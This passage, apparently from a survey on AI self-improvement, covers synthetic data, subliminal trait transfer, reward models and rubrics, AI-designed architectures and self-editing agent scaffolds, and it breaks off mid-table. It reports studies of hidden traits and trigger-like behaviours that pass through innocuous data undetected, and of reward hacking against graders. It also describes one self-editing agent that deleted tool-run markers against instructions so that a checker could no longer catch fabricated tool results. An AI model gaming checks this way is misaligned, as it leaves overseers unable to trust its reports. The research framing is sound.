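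*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. It measures collapse by comparing the mixture with the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, so the two results need not conflict. A laboratory that has run out of real text has no purely real dataset of that size to use instead.

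Neither result covers synthetic data that a developer has checked or has based on reliable sources, such as the Wikipedia articles Pleias used. Collapse is therefore a good reason to keep original data and select new data carefully, but it is weak evidence that the data route must stall. Because of the risk, DeepSeek filters mass-produced text out of the web pages it collects.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

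Careful selection doesn't catch everything. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls.
2. They gave it short sequences such as "192, 437, 362" and asked it to continue them.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
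4. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining sequences. The student came from the same base model as the teacher but never received the instruction about owls.

The student model often named the owl when asked for its favorite animal. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) adds that traits also passed through code and reasoning traces, but the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

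Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting weights that the teacher and student share. An instruction to love owls slightly shifts many of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the shift in the numbers by changing in much the same direction as the teacher, which also moves its preferences toward owls. In a network with different starting weights, the same numbers are not linked to owls in the same way, so training on them need not change that preference.

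Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and makes only restricted changes to a model. Feng and colleagues found that a student with the most restricted adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights could all change freely. But the unrestricted students also acquired the preference when trained on far more data, so adapters strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it.

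Traits can also sometimes transfer between models that do not share a base model. Tang and colleagues trained small open models under many settings and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student trained without the trait. This happened in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student were the same model and in 14 percent when they had different architectures. The typical effect was also much smaller with different architectures, at 2.5 percentage points instead of 35 for one model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families.

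More serious traits than a love of owls can pass between models in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. A student trained on this teacher's number sequences and its probabilities for them tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent before training. Another student learned part of a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. It answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

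A reviewer can read the number sequences but cannot tell from them that the student will cheat at chess. Like the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, the trait passes to the next generation without appearing in anything a reviewer would think to remove.

Testing the student can also miss an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student with a system prompt that named it ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers about favorite animals, but with a prompt that named it Qwen, it did so in only 1 percent. A laboratory that tested the student only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that nothing had passed on.

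On-policy distillation leaves even less for a reviewer to inspect, because the student generates the text and the teacher transmits the trait through the probabilities it assigns to that text. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred preferences with less training than number sequences did. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not stop it when the teacher and student were the same model. A teacher from another model family would be safer in this respect, but when a laboratory distills its own specialist models into one, as DeepSeek did, the teachers and student probably share a base model.

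## Earlier models as graders and reward models

In distillation, a later model imitates an earlier model's outputs. The earlier model can instead grade the later model's own attempts, and training then reinforces those that score well. The later model may learn to produce answers that the grader could not have written, but it may also learn to produce answers that score well without being good.

### From comparisons to a reward model

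Most people would struggle to give an essay 7.3 out of 10 consistently, but can usually say which of two essays is better. Developers turn such choices into a reward model as follows:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers copy a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the reward r.
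3. They assume that the gap between two rewards determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer:

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

4. Training adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices more probable, by minimizing −ln P for each choice.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model toward high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behavior.

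The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If both answers have the same reward, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A's reward is 2 higher, its chance is 88 percent. The loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the weights much more.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model makes some of these comparisons using written principles. The model first criticized and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, then trained on the revisions. Next it chose between pairs of answers according to a principle, such as preferring the less harmful one, and Anthropic used its choices to train a reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei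 and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubric-based training back to this method, which applied one fixed set of principles to every task.

### Rubrics, steps and tools

A rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain or avoid, with a weight for each item. For a question about a severe headache, it might give 5 points for mentioning a stiff neck as a warning sign, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. A model judge checks the answer against each item. An answer that misses only the advice on urgent care earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

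According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all report using criteria of this kind. GLM-5's criteria include creativity and consistency over long dialogues, which no program can check. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model. The network that writes V4's answers also grades them, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities at the same time.

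Other graders check the working as well as the answer, because two errors in a calculation can cancel out and leave a correct answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three kinds. An outcome grader judges only the final answer, a process grader also judges every step, and a third kind does the same but writes its reasons before each judgment. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses ProcessBench, a test in which the grader must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a grader that approves everything gets zero.

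Graders can also use tools. A language model checking an essay against a 200-word limit may miscount the words, but a short program will count them exactly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to write and run programs while grading. It earned full reward only if its verdict was right, its output had the required format, and its code ran without errors in at most three calls. It beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7 percent when choosing between two answers. At one model size, a version trained repeatedly on its own successful judgments slightly outperformed one that had started from a stronger model's examples. The agent in *RLAR* (2026) matches its graders to the task, writing a checking script for mathematics or code and downloading an existing reward model for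 creative work.

### What a grader can recognize

If a grader cannot tell a brilliant research idea from a merely fluent one, training against it gives a model no reason to produce the brilliant one. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the quality of the grading signal sets the ceiling of any self-improvement loop. They order the signals from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
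|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | Covers few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Running code against tests | Tests can miss errors |
| Learned judge | A reward model, or a model with a rubric | Limited by the judge's own competence |
| The model's own confidence | Agreement among its own answers | Rewards confident mistakes |

The less reliable signals cover more tasks. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has worked best near the top of the table, though they call this a qualitative pattern and have not measured it. In one experiment in their survey, models criticized and rewrote their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount they changed per round fell by 55 percent, and they mostly rephrased what they had. When a single verification step was added in the third round, the models began making larger changes again.

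Research includes tasks from every row of the table. A program can time a kernel, and a perfect proof checker can verify a proof, though it cannot determine whether the theorem was worth proving. Judging a research proposal requires something closer to a learned judge. Chen and colleagues cite a test of twelve frontier models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, in which the models were consistently too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound.

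### How selection finds the grader's mistakes

A limited grader would do little harm if progress simply stopped at its limit. But *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the score, and it can do so by raising the bias. Researchers call this reward hacking.

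Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are correct, and the grader gives each of these 8 points. It gives ordinary wrong answers 2 points. But one answer in 200 is wrong in a way that fools the grader, which gives it 10. The grader therefore misjudges only 0.5 percent of answers. The developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that this answer is correct is

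0.995ⁿ − 0.895ⁿ

because no answer may fool the grader and at least one must be correct.

| Answers generated | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer fooled the grader | Average score of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
| 16 | 75% | 8% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 82% | 15% | 8.1 |
| 256 | 28% | 72% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99% | 10.0 |

With 1,000 answers to choose from, the developer does worse than by picking one at random, even though the score makes the chosen answer look nearly perfect, because the mistakes outscore the correct answers. If the grader gave both 8 points and the developer chose randomly among the top answers, the chance of a correct choice would rise to about 95 percent as the number of answers grew, then level off. A pass-or-fail grade is safer in this respect, but reinforcement learning removes some of that protection because it also makes the model produce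 more of whatever passes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall with real reward models. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the team used to train smaller reward models. The team then optimized a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the large one. For choosing the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

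R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors catch up. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results. A language model five times as large did not reach the peak any sooner, which is mildly encouraging for successors, but both were tiny by current standards.

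Adding more comparisons increases the gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight model standing in for people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40 percent. The exact curve is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fits almost as well.

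Rubrics do not prevent the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and used three frontier models from different companies as a reference panel. At regular intervals, they examined the rubric items for which the model had newly begun to receive credit. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of these items that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A typical mistake was passing an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

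With the strong judge, the rubric still had a gap. The panel comparing medical answers preferred the trained model on 86 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 percent when it did not. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The reference graders in these studies are also models and could be wrong. But as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains, a fixed bias would only shift a grader's score curve up or down, so it could not make one grader's scores fall while another's rise. The paper's method hides some rubric items at random in each training step, so the model never trains twice against the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, and other developers combine several reward models.

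### Graders that favor their own answers

Combining graders works best if they make different mistakes, but related models may make the same ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. To account for differences in quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric barely changed this bias. Showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding them offers little protection.

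Those rankings can't yet be checked against an independent standard, because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". Some judges were more than 50 percent more likely to pass an answer that failed a requirement if it was their own. On coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing answer if it was its own, although 97 percent of its verdicts were right. On the simpler instructions, most of the differences were too small to be certain. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

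For a laboratory that builds successor models, a judge's bias toward related models matters more than its bias toward itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that function similarly to them. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, one model tended to favor its own successors. Pombal and colleagues also cite studies in which judges favored models trained on data the judges had generated. If a laboratory uses one model as both teacher and grader, some of the improvement it measures could therefore come from the new model's resemblance to the grader.

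### Whether a grader must be as good as its student

A grader doesn't have to be able to do the work itself. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. If judging is easier than producing, training with a grader can teach a model to do things that neither the model nor the grader could do before.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors. The team therefore trained a grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, ½ or 1. The grader earned more reward the closer its score was to the expert's, but it could guess the right score while inventing faults in the proof. So the team trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Using the second grader in training raised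 the average quality of the first grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader itself.

The team then used the proof grader to train a model to write proofs. When that model's proofs became too hard to grade in one attempt, the team ran the grader many times and used the second grader to confirm any faults it found. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the result. This is strong evidence that graders can improve along with the models they train, at least in mathematics, where experts agree on what counts as an error.

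A grader may be less capable than its student. Suppose it labels answers as right or wrong and mislabels one in five at random. A capable student cannot predict the mistakes, so the easiest thing to learn is the correct rule behind the other labels. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 performed much better than its supervisor on language tasks. The method worked much less well for training reward models, and Anthropic has since had AI agents work on the problem. Aouad and colleagues found that reward models kept improving with more comparisons even when noise had reversed a third of the labels.

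The argument depends on the grader's mistakes being random. If a grader consistently favors long answers, a student can learn to write them. In Ansari and colleagues' main test, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average. A grader's preference for its own style is equally consistent.

### What people can read

Faults in a rubric are easier to diagnose than faults in a reward model because a person can read the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted almost 13,000 rubric items by what they rewarded, and found that 90 percent of the weight was for including something in the answer, while less than 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance plausibly explains the long, less accurate answers, and adding items that penalize errors and padding might fix the problem. A developer who found the same fault in a reward model would have to infer the cause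 from its scores, because the model's standards are encoded in billions of parameters.

However, a neural network still applies the rubric, and its successor can apply a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" differently. When the same network writes and grades answers, as in DeepSeek-V4, training also changes the grader, so the standard can shift while the written rubric stays the same. A laboratory can check for this by having each new version of the grader score a fixed set of answers that people have already marked.

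## AI-designed architectures and learning algorithms

A network's design determines what it can compute and how it changes when training reinforces the attempts a grader selects. This route covers four parts of that design. The structure is the arrangement of layers and the operations inside them. The loss function is the formula that training minimizes, and the optimizer turns the measured error into small changes to the weights. In reinforcement learning, a learning rule also specifies what an agent should predict and how rewards should change its behavior. Changes to these parts accounted for much of the ZGCM team's fourfold gain in efficiency.

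### From a fixed menu to new code

Programs searched for neural network designs years before language models could write code. In neural architecture search, people listed the options for each design choice, such as four ways to connect two layers, and a program looked for the best combination. Ten choices with four options each give about a million designs, but all of them use only the components people listed.

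A language model can write a new component as code, so any design that runs is now a candidate, though many of the designs it writes do not. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their system, ASI-ARCH, with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that, like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, improves code by repeated trial. When both used the same language model, 37 percent of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced a valid result, compared with 8 percent of OpenEvolve's.

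### 1,773 experiments on linear attention

Standard attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, compares every token with all those before it. Doubling the length of a text therefore quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token, so the work only doubles, but the memory can't hold everything. DeltaNet, a human design, stores associations between tokens and corrects them as it reads. ASI-ARCH tried to improve on it by repeating four steps:

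1. A language model reads summaries of earlier experiments and notes from about 100 research papers, then writes a new design as code.
2. Further checks reject near-copies of old designs and code with obvious faults.
3. The system trains a network of 20 million weights on a billion tokens. It discards any network with a suspiciously low error, which probably has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.
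4. It scores the design on training error, benchmarks and a language model's opinion, and writes down lessons for later attempts.

The search ran 1,773 experiments and used about 10,000 GPU hours, or 5.6 per experiment. Of the designs that beat DeltaNet, the team retested about 150 at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. The team then trained five of them at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running 100 GPUs for a little over eight days.

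The best AI design averaged 52.01 on 14 tests, and DeltaNet averaged 51.04. Xu and colleagues stress that this gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times the 0.34 gained by Mamba2, a strong human design. But both gains are small, and the tests are noisy. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, mostly because of one test of yes-or-no questions. That test moved its average by 0.47 points, about half the best AI design's gain. Picking the best of five designs also makes the gain look larger. The five designs gained an average of 0.56 points, and only 0.29 on the six tests that the search had not used.

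The new designs also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times the memory. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison does not account for DeltaNet's faster training.

The system was not limited to a fixed set of design options, but few of its ideas were classified as original. A language model that traced the origin of each idea attributed 52 percent to the human papers, 38 percent to lessons from earlier experiments and 10 percent to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was under 7 percent.

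### Sixteen AI researchers

A search by Liu, An and colleagues, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), produced a more convincing result from far fewer experiments. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra backgrounds in different disciplines and had them try to improve Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a newer human design. The team made 80 proposals and tested 63 of them at 150 million weights. Every candidate got the same amount of compute, so a design that needed more compute per token trained on fewer tokens. The rules also excluded designs that trained much more slowly than GDN2.

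The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), developed in stages. One agent added a second memory to GDN2, a single vector that supplies the same general context to every query. An agent with a background in adaptive filtering then rescaled the corrections to the memory. The next version corrected GDN2's original memory first and the vector second, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another agent responded to this failure by reversing the order, so that the vector is corrected first and the original memory is then corrected for the error that remains.

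| Test | GDN2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning (percent) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts planted in a text (percent) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

At the larger size, CFDN won in every category, including retrieval from real documents, which the search had never measured. But its lead in finding planted facts shrank from 4 points to 0.4, while in common-sense reasoning it went from slightly behind to almost 2 points ahead. Among the three human designs in the comparison, GDN2 had the best common-sense score at 150 million weights and the worst at 1.3 billion. Some of this is noise, but it shows that tests on a small model may reveal little about a larger one.

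The team's different backgrounds also seemed to help. Without them, the best design scored 0.54 on the search's combined measure of improvement, compared with 1.04 for CFDN. The comparison uses only one run of each kind, so luck could explain part of the difference.

### A learning rule that no one wrote

In a typical human-designed rule for reinforcement learning, the agent predicts how much reward it will collect, and training makes an action more likely if the outcome is better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same people published a machine-discovered rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

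Agents trained by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) make extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, which serves as the learning rule, uses these predictions and the agent's rewards to set the loss that the agent trains on. This network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents play different games under the same rule, and the system calculates how a small change to the rule would affect their performance, then changes it accordingly. After many such changes, the agents learn well.

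The team discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and used it, unchanged, to train agents in two other collections of games. A second version learned from all three collections. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several hard benchmarks, and it also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it. However, these agents play games, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models. A better game player also does not help to discover the next rule, so the gains do not feed back into the discovery process.

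Agents have also worked on the algorithms used to train language models. A common one, GRPO, compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ASI-ARCH group's later system found algorithms that beat GRPO by up to 11.67 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, or three or four more correct answers out of 30. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), which covers a similar search, warns that its own evidence comes mainly from mathematics and a limited range of models.

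### When the better design loses the small test

Architecture searches have to rely on small models. By the rule of six operations per weight per training token, an ASI-ARCH experiment took about 10¹⁷ operations, and ASI-ARCH's largest test took about 10²⁰. Training the flagship model K2 took roughly 17,000 times as many operations as that test.

The best design at 10¹⁷ operations may not be the best at 10²⁴. Suppose two designs have the following errors, counting only the part that better training could remove, where x is the training compute divided by 10¹⁸:

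Design A: 2.0 × x^(−0.05)

Design B: 2.1 × x^(−0.06)

| Operations | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.000 | 2.100 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.589 | 1.593 |
| 10²² | 1.262 | 1.208 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.002 | 0.917 |

Design B starts out worse than design A but improves faster as compute increases, and the two perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. At 10¹⁸ operations, a laboratory would need 2.3 times as much compute to match A's result with B. At 10²⁴, it would need six times as much to match B's result with A. A search that kept only the best designs at 10¹⁸ operations would therefore discard B, even though B is better at larger scales.

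The usual remedy is to test each design at several sizes and extend the curves. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in industry and offers academics a version with five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. In the example, B's disadvantage shrinks from 5 percent to 0.3 percent over that range, so a researcher should suspect that B might do better at larger budgets. But 0.3 percent is also about the typical error of *ArchSpace*'s fitted curves, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction when extending the curve another four powers of ten.

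A new design may also perform worse than the old one because it was trained with settings that suit the old one. ArchSpace's smallest test reuses the old settings and trains five models. Its most thorough test tries 16 combinations of settings for each of four to six model sizes at every budget, which requires training between 320 and 480 models. An agent that can invent a design in minutes may therefore need a long time to test it.

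Small-scale searches sometimes find designs that still work well in larger models. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) reports that designs from one such search had lower errors than Llama 3.2 at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion weights.

### Where past progress came from

According to one well-known estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible. The changes they tested on small models gave a combined factor of less than 10, and including their estimates for untested inventions brought the total to less than 100.

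They then trained networks of several sizes. The LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer arrived in 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget for a notable model gave an overall gain of about 3,360, made up of three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

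The switch to transformers accounts for the factor of 352. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, accounts for the factor of 3.7, and other changes account for the remaining 2.6. Measured in doublings, the first two make up 88 percent of the progress, and both produce larger gains at larger scales.

The exact total deserves little confidence, because the largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million weights and changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Other researchers also interpret the history differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000, fitted curves to published results and found that changes in slope had contributed very little. *From AGI to ASI* attributes progress more to many incremental changes than to a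 few breakthroughs. Gundlach's evidence seems better on this point, because the experiments varied algorithms and budgets separately, whereas in published results newer algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together.

This has mixed implications for automated search. The transformer already beat the LSTM in small experiments, so a search at that scale could have found it, though the results would have greatly understated its value. Chinchilla scaling would have been easier to miss, because it had little advantage at the sizes researchers first tested. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt small models and help large ones, which thousands of small experiments could miss entirely.

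If most gains depend on scale, a sudden leap in algorithms would also improve capability less than its size suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 20 and A at 10, capability is 200. Making the algorithms a hundred times better raises it only to 400, and any further gain requires more compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because budgets were growing. AI researchers with a fixed budget might look for, and find, methods that depend less on scale.

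### Five minutes or three months

AI systems can test small designs quickly. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent tested designs with about 8.6 million weights in five-minute training runs. But a new architecture can feed back into AI development only after larger tests and the roughly three months it takes to pretrain a frontier model. A better reinforcement learning algorithm can feed back sooner, since post-training the K2 flagship took 13.3 days.

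Neither ASI-ARCH nor the CFDN team completed this larger cycle. Both used OpenAI's models to do the research, and their new designs did not go into those models.

### A design that fits on a page

An architecture is much easier to read than a file of weights. CFDN's central idea, for example, is to correct the shared memory first and then use the other memory for the error that remains. It is far less clear why this should help common-sense reasoning at 1.3 billion weights but not at 150 million.

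People also design components without being able to explain why they work. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, introduced a component that many language models now use. He offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

DiscoRL's rule is harder to interpret because it is a neural network, which nobody can write out as a short equation. Oh and colleagues still learned from studying its predictions that some of them anticipate large rewards shortly before they occur.

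Without an explanation of why a design works in a small model, it is harder to predict whether it will work in a large one. If researchers knew the reason, they might be able to tell whether it would still hold at the larger size. Otherwise, they have to train the large model to find out.

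## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds and tools

A coding agent can rewrite its own scaffold and test the result within minutes or hours because the model's weights stay the same, whereas testing a new architecture requires training a network.

### How a scaffold helps a fixed model

A scaffold can raise a model's performance in several ways:

- Prompts tell the model how to approach a task, for example by reproducing a bug before trying to fix it.
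- Tool definitions list the operations that the model can request, such as searching files or running tests.
- Memory keeps notes outside the text that the model is currently reading, so a lesson from one task can help with the next.
- Retry rules determine when the model tries again and how the scaffold picks the best attempt.
- Division of work gives parts of a task to separate agents, for example one that writes code and another that reviews it.

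Suppose a program has five independent parts, and a model gets each part right 60 percent of the time. Its chance of producing a correct program depends on the scaffold:

One attempt at the whole program: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

Three attempts at the whole program: 1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)³ ≈ 0.22

Up to three attempts at each part: (1 − 0.4³)⁵ ≈ 0.72

Working part by part raises the success rate from 22 to 72 percent, although the model writes no more code than in three full attempts. But the scaffold needs a reliable test for each part.

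### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a simple self-editing scaffold. Their "improver" is a short program that takes some code and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems:

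I₁ = I₀(I₀), I₂ = I₁(I₁), I₃ = I₂(I₂)

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold resembles a compiler that compiles itself, except that the compiler stops changing after the second build, while a language model can generate a different search method each time. The methods GPT-4 generated included simulated annealing, which engineers have used since the 1980s to place gates on chips.

With GPT-4, average performance rose over the first few rounds. One improved version also beat the original on five problems that were not used to develop it. On one of these, which required finding values that make a logical formula true, the score rose from 21 to 75 percent. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell.

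### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil everything that follows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that keeps an archive of agents instead. It works as follows:

1. The archive starts with one simple agent. It runs on a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files.
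2. The system picks a parent from the archive.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
4. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents take a longer test.
6. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

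An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to explore the weaker agent. Weaker agents can have stronger descendants, and the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

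One useful edit replaced the agent's original editor with a new tool. The tool replaces a passage in a file with new text, but makes no change if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best solution.

The system made 80 new agents in each run. The table gives the best scores on subsets of SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

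| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Edits by the unimproved starting agent could produce 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Self-editing added the other 11, but these may partly reflect extra spending, since a full run cost about $22,000 and a run without self-editing about $10,000. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that much of the progress in self-evolving agents comes from better engineering rather than recursive improvement.

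In a separate experiment, an agent gamed the measure used to score it. Claude sometimes claimed to have run a tool and invented the result, so the researchers set the system to find agents that did this less. The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and a hidden checker searched for those markers in Claude's own text, where they would show that Claude had imitated a tool's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the checker's code.

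### Whether the agents got better at improving

A higher coding score doesn't prove that an agent has become better at improving agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that the two go together, since editing an agent is itself a coding task. One result supports this assumption. In the full system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the starting agent made every edit. But people wrote the procedure for deciding what to improve, and the agents could not change it.

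*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The researchers evolved hyperagents on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference would accept and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then tested the evolved hyperagents on a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For this test, they froze the meta agent, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the initial task agent.

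| Carried over from the first two jobs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
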